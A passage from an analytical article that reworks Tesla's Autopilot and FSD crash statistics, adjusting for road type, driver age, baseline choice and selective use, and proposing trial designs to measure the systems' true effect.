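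Finally, Goodall estimated the relative risk of the two road types from SHRP 2, a study of people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. The study had recruited many young and old drivers, so Goodall reweighted its miles to match the ages of licensed drivers in the United States. For example, people aged 16 to 24 were 37% of the sample but only 12% of licensed drivers, so each of their miles counted as 0.32 of a mile. After this reweighting, severe or police-reportable crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them.

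The first quarter of 2021 shows how the reweighting works. Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. If the rate off freeways is 2.01 times the freeway rate, then

23.9 = freeway rate × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01)

which gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall then recombined these rates using the SHRP 2 mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads:

(0.28 × 22.3) + (0.72 × 44.9) ≈ 38.6

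The same steps raise the rate for driving without Autopilot only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the SHRP 2 mix. The rate ratio for that quarter rises from 0.49 to 0.78.

Over all 11 quarters, adjusting for the roads shrinks Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%. The adjusted crash rate with Autopilot was 9% higher than the rate without it in the last quarter of 2019, but 32% lower in the next quarter. It was about 2% lower on average in the first six quarters and 19% lower in the last five. Better software could explain that change, but so could the pandemic, which began during the seventh quarter and changed how people drove. Goodall could not calculate confidence intervals because Tesla did not publish its crash counts or miles driven.

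Goodall then adjusted for age. In SHRP 2, drivers aged 16 to 24 had 1,413 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, those aged 40 to 54 had 501, and those aged 75 or over had 1,059. A 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners found that fewer than 1% were under 25 and almost half were between 55 and 74. At the SHRP 2 rates for each age group, Tesla owners would have 617 crashes per 100 million miles and licensed drivers in general would have 685. Tesla's reported crash rates would therefore be about 11% higher if its drivers had the same mix of ages as licensed drivers in general.

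| Step | Autopilot, crashes per 100 million miles | Without Autopilot, crashes per 100 million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 0.57 |
| Adjusted for roads | 44.6 | 49.4 | 0.90 |
| Adjusted for roads and age | about 49 | about 55 | 0.90 |

The age adjustment raises both rates equally, so it leaves the ratio alone. It matters for comparing Teslas with the general public, and there its effect is surprisingly small. Tesla has very few teenage drivers, but it also has more than the usual share of drivers over 75, and these partly cancel out. (Goodall writes that people over 75 are under-represented among Tesla owners, but the paper's table puts them at 10.3% of owners and 7% of licensed drivers. If their true share were half as large and the rest were aged 55 to 74, the correction would be 15%.)

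The adjustment assumes that owners of all ages use Autopilot equally, and that the owner is the one driving. It also uses a 2018 survey, from when Tesla had sold far fewer cars than it has now. Two people of the same age can still differ in income, drinking or patience.

### How firm the 10% figure is

The SHRP 2 freeway share of 28% has no effect on the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because it enters both adjusted rates in the same way. The result depends on three other numbers. If k is the crash rate off freeways divided by the crash rate on them, then

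adjusted ratio = 0.57 × (0.30 + 0.70k) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07k)

With Goodall's k of 2.01, the adjusted ratio is 0.90. At a k of about 2.3, it reaches 1 and Autopilot's advantage disappears. The table shows the adjusted ratios using road ratios from other crash data.

| Crashes used to compare the roads | k | Autopilot's adjusted rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2, airbag crashes | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| SHRP 2, severe crashes only | 1.8 | 0.85 |
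| SHRP 2, severe and police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Pennsylvania, all reportable crashes in 2024 | 2.8 | 1.15 |
| Manually driven Teslas, major collisions in 2025 | 3.5 | 1.34 |

Depending on the row, Autopilot either nearly halved crashes or increased them by a third.

Goodall's judgment that severe and police-reportable crashes most closely match Tesla's definition is doubtful. In SHRP 2 these crashes happened 668 times per 100 million miles, while manually driven Teslas had 48.7 crashes over the same distance. Tesla's figure is much closer to the SHRP 2 rate for airbag crashes, which was 27. Airbag crashes would have been the natural choice, but SHRP 2 recorded only about nine.

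Tesla has since published the numbers that Goodall lacked. In the North American data on its European dashboard, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways in 2025 and 0.75 on other roads, which gives the k of 3.5 in the last row. This row deserves more weight than the first because the sample is very large and the definition of a crash is nearly the same as in the old reports.

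The last row still mixes two sources that divide roads differently. Tesla classifies 46% of manual miles in 2025 as highway miles, whereas Goodall used 30%, from the MIT study. Combining 46% with Goodall's k of 2.01 would make Autopilot look better, with an adjusted ratio of 0.82. With Tesla's k of 3.5, the ratio would be 1.14.

The MIT study also covered few cars, mostly around Boston and early in 2018, before the first of the quarterly reports. Its estimate that 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads is the most reliable of the three inputs. Goodall cites a study of Cadillacs in which drivers did 99% of their Super Cruise miles on freeways, and another of a Range Rover and a Volvo in which 81% to 93% of the miles driven with similar systems were on freeways. The adjusted ratio would be 0.84 if the true share for Autopilot was 85%, and 0.96 if it was 99%.

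Goodall had no crash counts by road type for Autopilot, so the method also assumes that k is the same with the system on and off, which is harder to test. The calculation therefore could not show whether Autopilot prevented crashes on freeways but caused them on the few other roads where people tried it.

The same road adjustment would give a ratio of about 0.61, or 39% fewer crashes, with the figures Tesla revised in 2023. But that revision remains unexplained, so the original figures are the better basis.

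The study is strong evidence that road mix could explain most of the difference in Tesla's early reports, but only weak evidence that Autopilot made driving 10% safer or affected safety at all. Goodall called it a "planning level analysis" for people who might have access to better data.

Brad Templeton had made a similar adjustment in *Forbes* in 2020, using death rates to compare the roads, and also found that Autopilot's advantage narrowed substantially. Goodall warned that death rates could overstate the number of crashes on freeways, since crashes there happen at higher speed. In Pennsylvania, using death rates instead of crash rates would have made little difference, because other roads have 2.8 times the crashes and 3.1 times the deaths per mile of the Turnpike and interstates combined.

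Nobody appears to have repeated Goodall's calculation on later Autopilot data. Tesla changed its categories starting with its report for the second quarter of 2021, and Goodall could not tell how the new categories corresponded to the old ones.

### Standardising Tesla's FSD figures

Tesla's newer figures are easier to adjust because the company now separates highways from other roads. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a paper on driving software like Tesla's, calls the company's statistics "useful early signals" but says that firm conclusions require carefully adjusting for exposure. The November 2025 page has enough information for a first attempt at that adjustment.

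The calculation needs the share of FSD miles on each type of road. According to Motorhead, 36% of the miles in that report were off the highway. Tesla's dashboard gives almost the same share, 37%, for cars with its newest hardware in North America in 2025. If the average US vehicle drove FSD's mix of roads, its rate of major collisions would be

(0.64 ÷ 1.5 million) + (0.36 ÷ 505,000) ≈ 1.14 per million miles

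That is one major collision every 878,000 miles, instead of the one every 699,000 that Tesla used. FSD's 5.11 million miles per major collision is 5.8 times the matched baseline and 7.3 times Tesla's original baseline. With a share of 37%, the matched figure would be 5.9 times instead of 5.8.

This calculation has to average the rates, not the distances. Averaging 1.5 million and 505,000 miles with the same weights would give 1.14 million miles and reduce FSD's advantage to a factor of 4.5, which is too low.

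The matched baseline has a weakness because it relies on Tesla's method of splitting the national rate by road type, which uses the proportions from Tesla's own manually driven cars. This method assumes that Americans in general divide their driving among road types as those Tesla drivers do, and that the relative risk of the roads is the same for both groups.

The assumption about risk looks reasonable. Tesla's baselines imply that other roads have 2.97 times the collision rate of highways. Koopman sees a large conflict between this and NHTSA's finding that the death rate is 1.92 times as high in rural areas as in urban ones. But NHTSA's ratio is for deaths rather than collisions, and both rural and urban areas have freeways. Pennsylvania's data provide a closer check, because the state counts crashes in which someone was hurt or a vehicle needed a tow. The rate of these crashes on other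 roads was 2.8 times the rate on limited-access roads in 2024 and 3.0 times in 2023.

The assumption about road use is more questionable. Tesla's three baselines are consistent only if about 42% of the average American's miles are on highways. In SHRP 2 the share was 28%. In Pennsylvania the Turnpike and interstates carry 26% of all miles, though the true highway share is somewhat higher because some other state highways are also freeways. If the national share is 28%, the same overall collision rate implies lower rates on both types of road, with one major collision every 1.69 million miles on highways and every 569,000 elsewhere. The baseline for FSD's mix of roads then rises to 989,000 miles, and FSD's advantage falls to a factor of 5.2.

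This also affects the figures for each type of road. Tesla's off-highway factor of 5.7 would fall to 5.1, even though the FSD figures would stay the same.

### Why two kinds of road are too few

Splitting roads into highways and everything else puts a fast suburban through road in the same group as a residential street. Tesla's dashboard uses four classes. Highways are limited-access motorways, arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors are the busier streets within a settlement, and local access roads are roads people use only to reach an address. The table shows how off-highway miles in North America are split by road class for FSD and for manual driving, and how often manually driven Teslas with active safety features have major collisions on each class.

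| Road class | Share of FSD's off-highway miles | Share of manual off-highway miles | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterials | 29% | 18% | 0.46 |
| Urban collectors | 60% | 61% | 0.76 |
| Local access roads | 12% | 21% | 1.00 |

Even off the highway, drivers use FSD more on safer roads. If manually driven Teslas were used on the same mix of off-highway roads as FSD, their collision rate on those roads would be about 7% lower. In a comparison that only separates highway from off-highway driving, that 7% difference looks like a benefit of FSD.

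Tesla's method for splitting the national rate works as well with four classes as with two. The next table applies it to the November 2025 claim. The rows with four classes use the dashboard's collision rates and mileage shares.

| Baseline | Miles per major collision, US | FSD's claimed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published it | 699,000 | 7.3 |
| Two classes, Tesla's baselines | 878,000 | 5.8 |
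| Two classes, 28% of US miles on highways | 989,000 | 5.2 |
| Four classes, Tesla's mix for the US | 900,000 | 5.7 |
| Four classes, 28% of US miles on highways | 1.07 million | 4.8 |

The last row assumes that Americans divide their off-highway miles between the three classes as Tesla owners do, which nobody has checked.

Road mix therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 in the claim. That is much less than the factor of 2.5 for the highway-only system in the toy example, because FSD's miles are more varied. Most of the claimed advantage remains after this adjustment. Correcting for the tow-away crashes in Tesla's baseline has a larger effect, a factor of 3.3. Together, the two corrections reduce the claimed factor from 7.3 to between 1.4 and 1.8. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise that figure. Any remaining advantage reflects the newer cars and their drivers as well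 as the software.

Four classes are still coarse enough to group together roads with different death rates. Pennsylvania's interstates have twice the death rate of its Turnpike, but both would be highways in Tesla's data. Tesla reasonably calls road class "a meaningful proxy" for how difficult the driving is, but it also accepts that drivers may use FSD in easier conditions within each class.

### A changing mix of roads

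Drivers are increasingly using FSD off the highway. In the first quarter of 2024, 27% of FSD miles in North America were off the highway, according to Tesla's dashboard. Tesla attributes the later increase to version 13, which it released at the end of that year. By October 2026, the share in Tesla's safety report had reached 42%, according to Motorhead.

The road adjustment shrinks as FSD's mix of roads moves closer to everyone else's. With Tesla's two-class baselines, the adjustment falls from 26% to 17% as the share rises from 36% to 42%.

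It also complicates any judgment about whether FSD is improving. At the collision rates in the 2025 dashboard, moving from 36% to 42% would shorten the distance between major collisions by about 6%, even if FSD became no worse on any road. Motorhead describes the latest figures as a significant deterioration, citing crash reports from January to September 2026. Airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose 186% from a year earlier off the highway, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536. If drivers used the systems more off the highway, crashes there would be expected to grow faster, as they did. Checking whether the crash rate rose on either type of road would require the number of miles driven there with Autopilot and FSD combined.

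The change in mix can also hide progress. If FSD became 6% safer on every road while its drivers made this shift, its overall rate would barely change. Tesla should therefore report the trend for each class of road, as its dashboard does for 2024 and 2025.

### What counts as a highway

All of these calculations depend on how Tesla separates highways from other roads. The dashboard describes highways as limited-access roads, usually with a median, that pedestrians and cyclists may not use. The November 2025 page is less specific. In a passage that Koopman quotes, Tesla says it classifies roads by characteristics "including map data routing classes, lane count and controlled access infrastructure". A four-lane state highway with junctions and driveways might count as a highway by the first two characteristics but not by the third.

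Suppose such roads do count as highways, and drivers use the system on interstates but not on state highways. At Pennsylvania's 2024 rates, the miles with the system on would have 0.55 deaths per 100 million, and the miles with it off would have 1.53. A system with no effect would look 2.8 times as safe on "highways", and reweighting highways against other roads would not reduce that difference. For all reportable crashes, it would look 2.4 times as safe.

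Tesla may define "highway" broadly. Its manually driven cars in North America do 46% of their miles on what it calls highways, while Pennsylvania's Turnpike and interstates carry 26% of the miles driven in that state. A broad definition could explain the gap, but Tesla owners may also simply use motorways more than other people do. The Pennsylvania figure also leaves out freeways that are not interstates. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the rule it uses to classify roads, with the miles and collisions for roads with and without full access control.

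## The same cars with the system on and off

Comparing Teslas on FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids most of the problems with the national average. Nearly all the cars in both groups are fairly new, heavy electric cars with automatic emergency braking. The same sensors detect the crashes, so both rates cover the same kind of crash. The comparison also matches the decision owners make on every trip about whether to switch the system on.

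Tesla's advantage is much smaller with this baseline. In February 2026, Drive Tesla Canada reported that cars using FSD in North America travelled 5.3 million miles per major collision. The table compares that distance with three baselines.

| Baseline, February 2026 | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven by hand | 855,000 | 6.2 |
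| Teslas with active safety features, driven by hand | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

Using modern Teslas driven manually as the baseline, instead of the US average, cuts Tesla's claimed safety advantage by a factor of 3.3, about as much as Benedetti's correction for tow-away crashes. Applying both corrections would remove the tow-away error twice, because manually driven Teslas have major collisions about as often as the average vehicle has airbag crashes.

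Koopman made the same substitution for highways in November 2025, and FSD's advantage there fell from a factor of 5.9 to 1.8. By July 2026 Tesla was reporting 5.5 million miles between collisions with FSD on all roads. If the figure for manual driving was still 2.2 million, FSD's was 2.5 times as high. That month Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of AI, claimed that cars using FSD went twice as many miles between collisions as cars driven manually, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* (2026).

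### Tesla's North American collision study

The most detailed version of this comparison is Study 5 in the dashboard that Tesla prepared for European regulators. It covers customers' driving in North America from January to October 2025, with the same months of 2024 for comparison. Tesla froze the data in October 2025 for an audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Over several months, Tesla and RDW checked which system was on in each crash, removed duplicates and compared the crashes with the cars' own records.

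The study has three groups. Cars with Tesla's newest hardware, Hardware 4, drove 1.9 billion miles on FSD. Teslas with active safety features were driven manually for 25 billion miles, and early Teslas without those features for 161 million.

Major collisions have the same definition as on Tesla's safety page. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds without firing an airbag or similar restraint.

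Tesla calculates a separate rate ratio for each class of road. On arterials, FSD had 29 major collisions in 201.4 million miles and manual driving had 1,153 in 2,510.8 million:

(29 ÷ 201.4) ÷ (1,153 ÷ 2,510.8) = 0.31

Tesla uses Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of rare events, to estimate how far chance could have moved this ratio. With only two groups, the 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the ratio by

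exp(1.96 × √(1/29 + 1/1,153)) ≈ 1.45

which gives a range from 0.22 to 0.45. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 29 FSD collisions.

The Poisson model assumes that the variance of the daily crash counts is about equal to their mean. Where the variance is more than twice the mean, Tesla switches to a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation. Only manual highway driving exceeded that threshold, with a mean of 8.0 major collisions a day and a variance of 29.3.

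| Road class | FSD, major collisions | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Rate ratio, major | 95% interval | Rate ratio, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.46–0.66 | 0.48 |
| Arterials | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.41 |
| Urban collectors | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.59 | 0.48 |
| Local access roads | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.79 | 0.52 |

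Tesla gives no combined ratio, but its figures allow us to calculate one. If cars on FSD had crashed at the manual rate on each class of road, they would have had about 752 major collisions. They had 382, so the ratio is 0.51. Comparing the overall rates without matching the roads would give 0.39. If the mix of roads was similar in the February 2026 figures, the same adjustment would lower the advantage there from 2.4 to about 1.9.

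This comparison is Tesla's strongest evidence. FSD had fewer collisions than manual driving on all four classes of road, and none of the intervals for major collisions comes close to 1. Minor collisions are about three times as common and have similar ratios. A twofold difference in airbag crashes would be a large benefit if the software caused it.

The change from 2024 to 2025 also favours FSD. On the three classes of non-highway road, FSD had 77 major collisions in the 2024 period, against 96 expected at manual rates, a ratio of 0.80. In 2025 it had 240, against 496 expected, a ratio of 0.48. Manual rates hardly changed. Drivers were using FSD more off the highway, which makes it less likely that they had become choosier about when to use it. Better software, such as version 13, is a natural explanation. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, which could easily be chance.

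But a falling ratio doesn't show how safe FSD is compared with a person. Suppose drivers' choices about when to use FSD would produce a ratio of 0.6 even if the software had no effect. FSD would then have raised the crash rate off the highway by a third in 2024 (0.80 ÷ 0.6) and cut it by a fifth in 2025 (0.48 ÷ 0.6). The software would have improved as much as the study suggests, but its benefit in 2025 would be far smaller.

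Goodall's study of Autopilot also used manually driven Teslas as its baseline. According to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, Goodall accepts that FSD seems to be doing "fairly well" on the surface but has little faith in the numbers because of Tesla's "past deceptions". The audit with RDW addresses part of that concern, but it cannot make the two groups comparable, which is the larger problem.

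### Why the oldest Teslas are a poor baseline

Tesla also compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have no active safety features, and reports 71% to 90% fewer major collisions with FSD. These Teslas are from before 2014 and never had the features, though the label suggests modern cars with the features switched off. Many have probably changed hands, and they do not record minor collisions. Tesla treats them as a stand-in for the average US vehicle because they are about as old.

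Comparisons within Tesla's fleet can be misleading. When people drive by hand, Teslas with active safety features have 67% fewer major collisions per mile on highways than the oldest Teslas, and 51% fewer on local access roads. An IIHS study that Tesla cites found that automatic emergency braking cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by about half, but it does much less for other kinds of crash. Lane-keeping features may add something, but a 67% cut in all major collisions from the features alone is hard to believe. Some of the gap must come from the age of the cars, their owners and how those owners drive.

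### Differences between the cars and their owners

The main comparison has a milder version of the same problem. Tesla limits the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4 but states no such limit for the manual group. Tesla says its cars drive more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States, so the 25 billion manual miles in ten months must come from most of the fleet, including many older cars. If newer Teslas crash less when driven manually, part of FSD's apparent benefit comes from the newer cars.

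The drivers differ too. FSD accounted for only 7% of the miles in the main comparison, and people who never use it drove many of the manual miles. Koopman suggests that owners who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers and live in wealthier areas with better roads. If FSD users crashed 20% less than other Tesla owners when driving manually, correcting for that would raise the ratio from 0.51 to 0.64 (0.51 ÷ 0.8).

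Tesla already has a way to measure this difference. Its Safety Score, which rates how safely an owner drives, has used a formula that predicts collisions per million miles from behaviour such as driving without a seat belt. The formula excludes miles on FSD and the five seconds after it switches off, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. Tesla could therefore compare the predicted collision rates of FSD users and other owners in manual driving. It would be better still to compare their actual rates.

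Tesla did restrict the manual group in its study of lane changes to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had turned on access to FSD. Between 6 October and 26 November 2025, cars on FSD made 163 million highway lane changes and had eight minor collisions, while manually driven cars made 106 million and had 528. The ratio of the FSD collision rate to the manual rate was 0.01 for lane changes, compared with 0.48 for all minor collisions on highways.

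A hundredfold difference probably reflects more than skill, because the study matches the cars and owners well but not the lane changes. FSD can wait for a comfortable gap, while a person may have to swerve around an obstacle or force their way over to an exit. Tesla might also count a bad FSD lane change as manual if the driver takes over partway through, but it doesn't explain how it classifies such cases.

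### When drivers switch the system on

Selective use is when drivers switch the system on in easier conditions and off in harder ones. Study 5 adjusts for drivers' choice of roads by comparing each class of road separately, but drivers probably also use the system selectively within each class. A driver might use FSD on a residential street at noon but turn it off on the same street when children are leaving school.

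Drivers often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe, according to research cited in a Reuters investigation in Carrier Management. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. Tesla warns in its manual that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, so a sensible owner will drive manually in a snowstorm.

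Tesla says it currently cannot break down its fleet-wide data by traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, such as the number of unprotected turns in a trip. But Tesla's *Safety Score* assigns risk levels to different late-night hours, so Tesla must know when at least some of its customers drive. An analyst who knew the time and place of each trip could also look up the weather.

In the daily crash counts, major highway collisions in manual driving were clustered on certain days far more than chance would produce, possibly because storms caused many of them. If so, drivers who avoid FSD on those days keep some of the most dangerous miles out of its record.

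Tesla's figures on horn use may be another sign of selective use. Off the highway, drivers honked 1.7 times per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 9.0 times when driving by hand. Tesla presents this as a sign of calmer driving. But a person has to press the horn in both cases, so the gap could also mean that people use FSD in calmer traffic, or that they are slower to honk when they are not steering.

Near misses are also an imperfect measure of safety, because counting them can rank roads differently from counting crashes. On local access roads, automatic emergency braking intervened 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving, the largest drop on any class of road. But major collisions fell by only 40% there, the smallest drop.

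Selective use can also make FSD look worse. Koopman describes ample anecdotal evidence of drunk drivers relying on it to get home, and tired drivers may do the same. The current Safety Score gives owners another reason to use FSD, because it counts every FSD mile as a perfect 100. An owner who scores 70 driving by hand can reach 85 by using FSD for half their miles, so the worst drivers have the most to gain. These effects could offset some of the bias in FSD's favour, but nobody has measured either.

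### How much selection would produce a ratio of 0.6

Local access roads had one major collision per million miles in manual driving and 0.6 with FSD. Here is an invented example in which the software has no effect but the result is the same. Suppose that easy miles have 0.5 collisions per million, and hard miles, such as those in snow, darkness or heavy traffic, have 2.5. A quarter of manual miles are hard:

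(0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 2.5) = 1.0

Drivers usually take over when conditions get hard, so only 5% of FSD miles are hard:

(0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 2.5) = 0.6

In this example, FSD appears to prevent 40% of major collisions, although it prevents none. The next table shows how few of FSD's miles would have to be hard to produce each of Tesla's ratios if FSD prevented no collisions. Every row assumes that a quarter of manual miles are hard.

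| Tesla's ratio | Hard miles 3 times as risky | Hard miles 5 times as risky | Hard miles 10 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local access roads, 0.60 | impossible | 5% | 11% |
| Highways, 0.55 | impossible | 2.5% | 9% |
| Urban collectors, 0.50 | impossible | 0% | 7% |
| Arterials, 0.31 | impossible | impossible | almost 0% |

"Impossible" means the ratio would stay above Tesla's even if drivers never used FSD on hard miles. For example, the ratio cannot fall below 0.67 when hard miles are three times as risky.

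Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. For comparison, drivers aged 16 to 24 in SHRP 2 crashed about 2.8 times as often as those aged 40 to 54, and manually driven Teslas have major collisions 4.7 times as often on local access roads as on highways. A single factor of that size would explain little or none of the gap unless drivers almost never used FSD in the riskier condition. Several factors together could explain more, since a snowy night in heavy traffic may be far more than five times as risky as a clear morning on the same road. The result for arterials is the hardest to attribute to selection, although it is based on only 29 collisions.

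Even weaker selection would make FSD look safer than it is. If hard miles are five times as risky and make up 15% of FSD's miles instead of 25%, a system with no effect would have a ratio of 0.8. Dividing Tesla's ratios by 0.8 gives 0.75 on local access roads, 0.69 on highways, 0.63 on urban collectors and 0.39 on arterials. FSD would still be preventing crashes, but fewer than Tesla reports. Some benefit seems more likely than none, but the size of the selection effect is unknown.

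### Crashes just after a handover

Under Tesla's five-second rule, a crash six seconds after a driver takes over counts as manual driving. This lowers FSD's crash rate but barely raises the manual rate, because people drive so many more miles by hand.

If FSD's actions led to 76 major collisions in 2025 that happened more than five seconds after it switched off, counting them would raise FSD's total in the study by 20% and the ratio from 0.51 to 0.61. Raising the ratio to 1 would take about 370 of these crashes, nearly as many as Tesla counted against FSD, which seems unlikely. Tesla could settle the question by repeating the study with windows of 10, 20 and 30 seconds.

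Some crashes count against FSD even though the driver caused them. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 drove straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing someone inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says the driver engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street. Tesla counts this as an FSD collision if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash, even if the software would have slowed for the turn.

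### The driver is part of the result

Even a perfectly matched version of Study 5 would measure the driver and the software together, so a ratio of 0.5 would not mean that the software alone drives twice as safely as a person. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks, and a crash rate would not include these near misses.

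Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities give an idea of how much the supervising driver contributes. Tesla chose routes full of difficult situations, and trained drivers completed them 611 times, covering roughly 22,900 kilometres. FSD had no collisions and passed about 99% of about 233,000 tests. But it failed 2,267 tests because the driver had to intervene, about one failure every 10 kilometres. One intervention may have counted as several failures, for instance at a junction with a traffic light, and Tesla classed none of them as safety-critical. Still, the lack of collisions depends partly on drivers who were ready to step in.

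The benefit of combining the driver and the system also depends on how closely the driver watches. Tesla reports that its monitoring system had warned the driver within the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes on FSD, which suggests that most drivers were paying attention by Tesla's standards. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people "text and drive", according to Carrier Management. If Tesla allowed this, drivers would be slower to take over, so the ratios in Study 5 would no longer apply.

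Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD with different supervision. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers a period when the cars had safety monitors. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, and Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. That rate isn't comparable to FSD's millions of miles per major collision, because the reporting rules for driverless cars cover much milder crashes.

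The combined safety of driver and software is the right measure for an owner who intends to supervise properly, but it doesn't show that software drives better than people. Koopman notes that IIHS regards features like FSD as conveniences, not safety features.

### Comparing the same driver on the same route

Tesla could remove much of the bias by comparing drivers with themselves. Many owners drive the same roads every week, sometimes with FSD and sometimes without. For each crash, an analyst would look up an earlier trip by the same driver in the same car, over the same stretch of road, at the same time of day and in similar weather. The driver's age, income and skill would be the same for both trips.

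Suppose there are 300 such pairs of trips. In 60, the driver used FSD on both trips or neither, so those pairs can't be used to estimate its effect. In 90, FSD was on during the trip with the crash and off during the other. In the remaining 150, it was off during the trip with the crash and on during the other. If FSD made no difference, the counts of 90 and 150 should be about equal. The estimated rate ratio is 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6.

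This design would still not account for drivers' reasons for turning FSD on or off that change from day to day. A driver who is late for work may switch FSD off to go faster, and the hurry could cause the crash. The design also covers only people who use both modes on the same roads. But it would need no experiment, and Tesla could include minor collisions to get enough crashes.

Tesla could also check for remaining bias by looking at crashes that FSD can hardly influence, such as those in which another car hits a Tesla that has been waiting at a red light for some time. If these were also 40% less common per mile with FSD on, the likely reason would be that drivers use FSD in lighter traffic or safer places. A similar rate with FSD on and off would make the main result much more convincing.

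### Giving access at random

Tesla could go further by running a randomised trial. It could pick owners who do not have FSD, give a random half free access for a year, and compare all major collisions in the two groups, whether FSD was on or off at the time. Because chance would decide who got access, the groups would be alike in age, location, car and driving habits, and in traits that nobody has thought to measure. Counting all of these collisions would also remove the problem of selective use and the argument over the seconds after a handover, because switching the system off would not take a crash out of the group's record.

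The difference between the groups would be smaller than the effect of FSD on the miles where people use it. Suppose the owners with access use FSD for 30% of their miles, those miles carry average risk, and FSD prevents 40% of the crashes on them. Their total crash rate would fall by 12%. The trial would need about 1,000 major collisions in the group without access to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. At the 2025 rate for manual driving, that would take 2 billion miles, or a year of driving by about 170,000 cars at 12,000 miles each. The group with access would need the same number of cars. If the trial also counted minor collisions, about 42,000 cars in each group would be enough.

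These are large numbers for a research project but not for Tesla, which has more than three million cars in the United States. Its customers were driving about 29 million miles a day on FSD by late April 2026, according to Electrek (2026). A free trial would also avoid taking the system away from people who had paid for it.

A randomised trial would answer the regulator's question of whether fewer people crash when they have access to FSD. It would not separate the software's effect from the driver's, and owners who accept a free trial might supervise less carefully than those who chose to pay. Tesla could also send new versions of the software to a random half of its FSD users a few weeks before the rest. That would show whether each version reduces crashes compared with the previous one, if Tesla again counted all of each driver's crashes.

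## Cars with the system against similar cars without it

Researchers can get some of the benefits of a randomised trial by comparing all the driving done in cars that have a system with all the driving done in similar cars that lack it. Crashes count whether the system was on or off, so selective use and last-second takeovers cannot improve the system's record.

But buyers choose which cars to own, whereas a trial would assign them, and carmakers often sell partial automation in a package with better headlights or brakes. The comparison also includes all the miles driven with the system off, which dilutes the system's measured effect.

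### How much the effect shrinks

Let s be the share of baseline crash risk on the miles where drivers use the system, and r the system's rate ratio on those miles. Baseline risk means the crashes these drivers would have without the system. The system changes s into s × r and leaves the other 1 − s alone, so

total rate ratio = (1 − s) + s × r = 1 − s(1 − r)

Suppose a group of drivers would have 1,000 crashes without the system, 150 of them on miles where they would use it (s = 0.15). If the system halves the risk on those miles (r = 0.5), it prevents 75 crashes, so total crashes fall by only 7.5%.

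The table shows the fall in total crashes for other values. In the last column, the system prevents every crash on the miles where drivers use it, so the fall equals s. A larger fall is possible only if having the system also changes how people drive when it is off.

| Share of baseline risk on miles with the system (s) | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 7.5% | 15% |
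| 0.30 | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 12% | 30% | 60% |

For a highway system, s is smaller than the share of miles driven with the system on, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes, according to *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for IIHS. If a typical driver used partial automation on half of their interstate miles, they would use it for 13% of their driving, but s would be only about 0.05.

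An analyst who has measured the total can work back to the effect on the miles that matter:

r = 1 − (1 − total rate ratio) ÷ s

This division magnifies any error. If s is 0.15 and the total is 0.925, give or take 0.05, then r could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83, so the system might prevent only a sixth of crashes on the miles where drivers use it, or most of them. An 80% chance of detecting a 7.5% fall would also require about 2,700 crashes in the group without the system, compared with about 50 to detect a halving directly.

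### NHTSA's finding on Autosteer

NHTSA published the best-known result from such a comparison on 19 January 2017, when it closed its investigation of the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. The investigation covered 43,781 Teslas, which were Model S cars from 2014 to 2016 and Model X cars from 2016. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) reported no defect. It also said, in a short passage, that the rate of airbag crashes "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

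Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 and added it to many existing cars by software update, so NHTSA could compare driving before and after the change. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles, not only those on Autopilot. Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents, and Musk tweeted the finding the same day.

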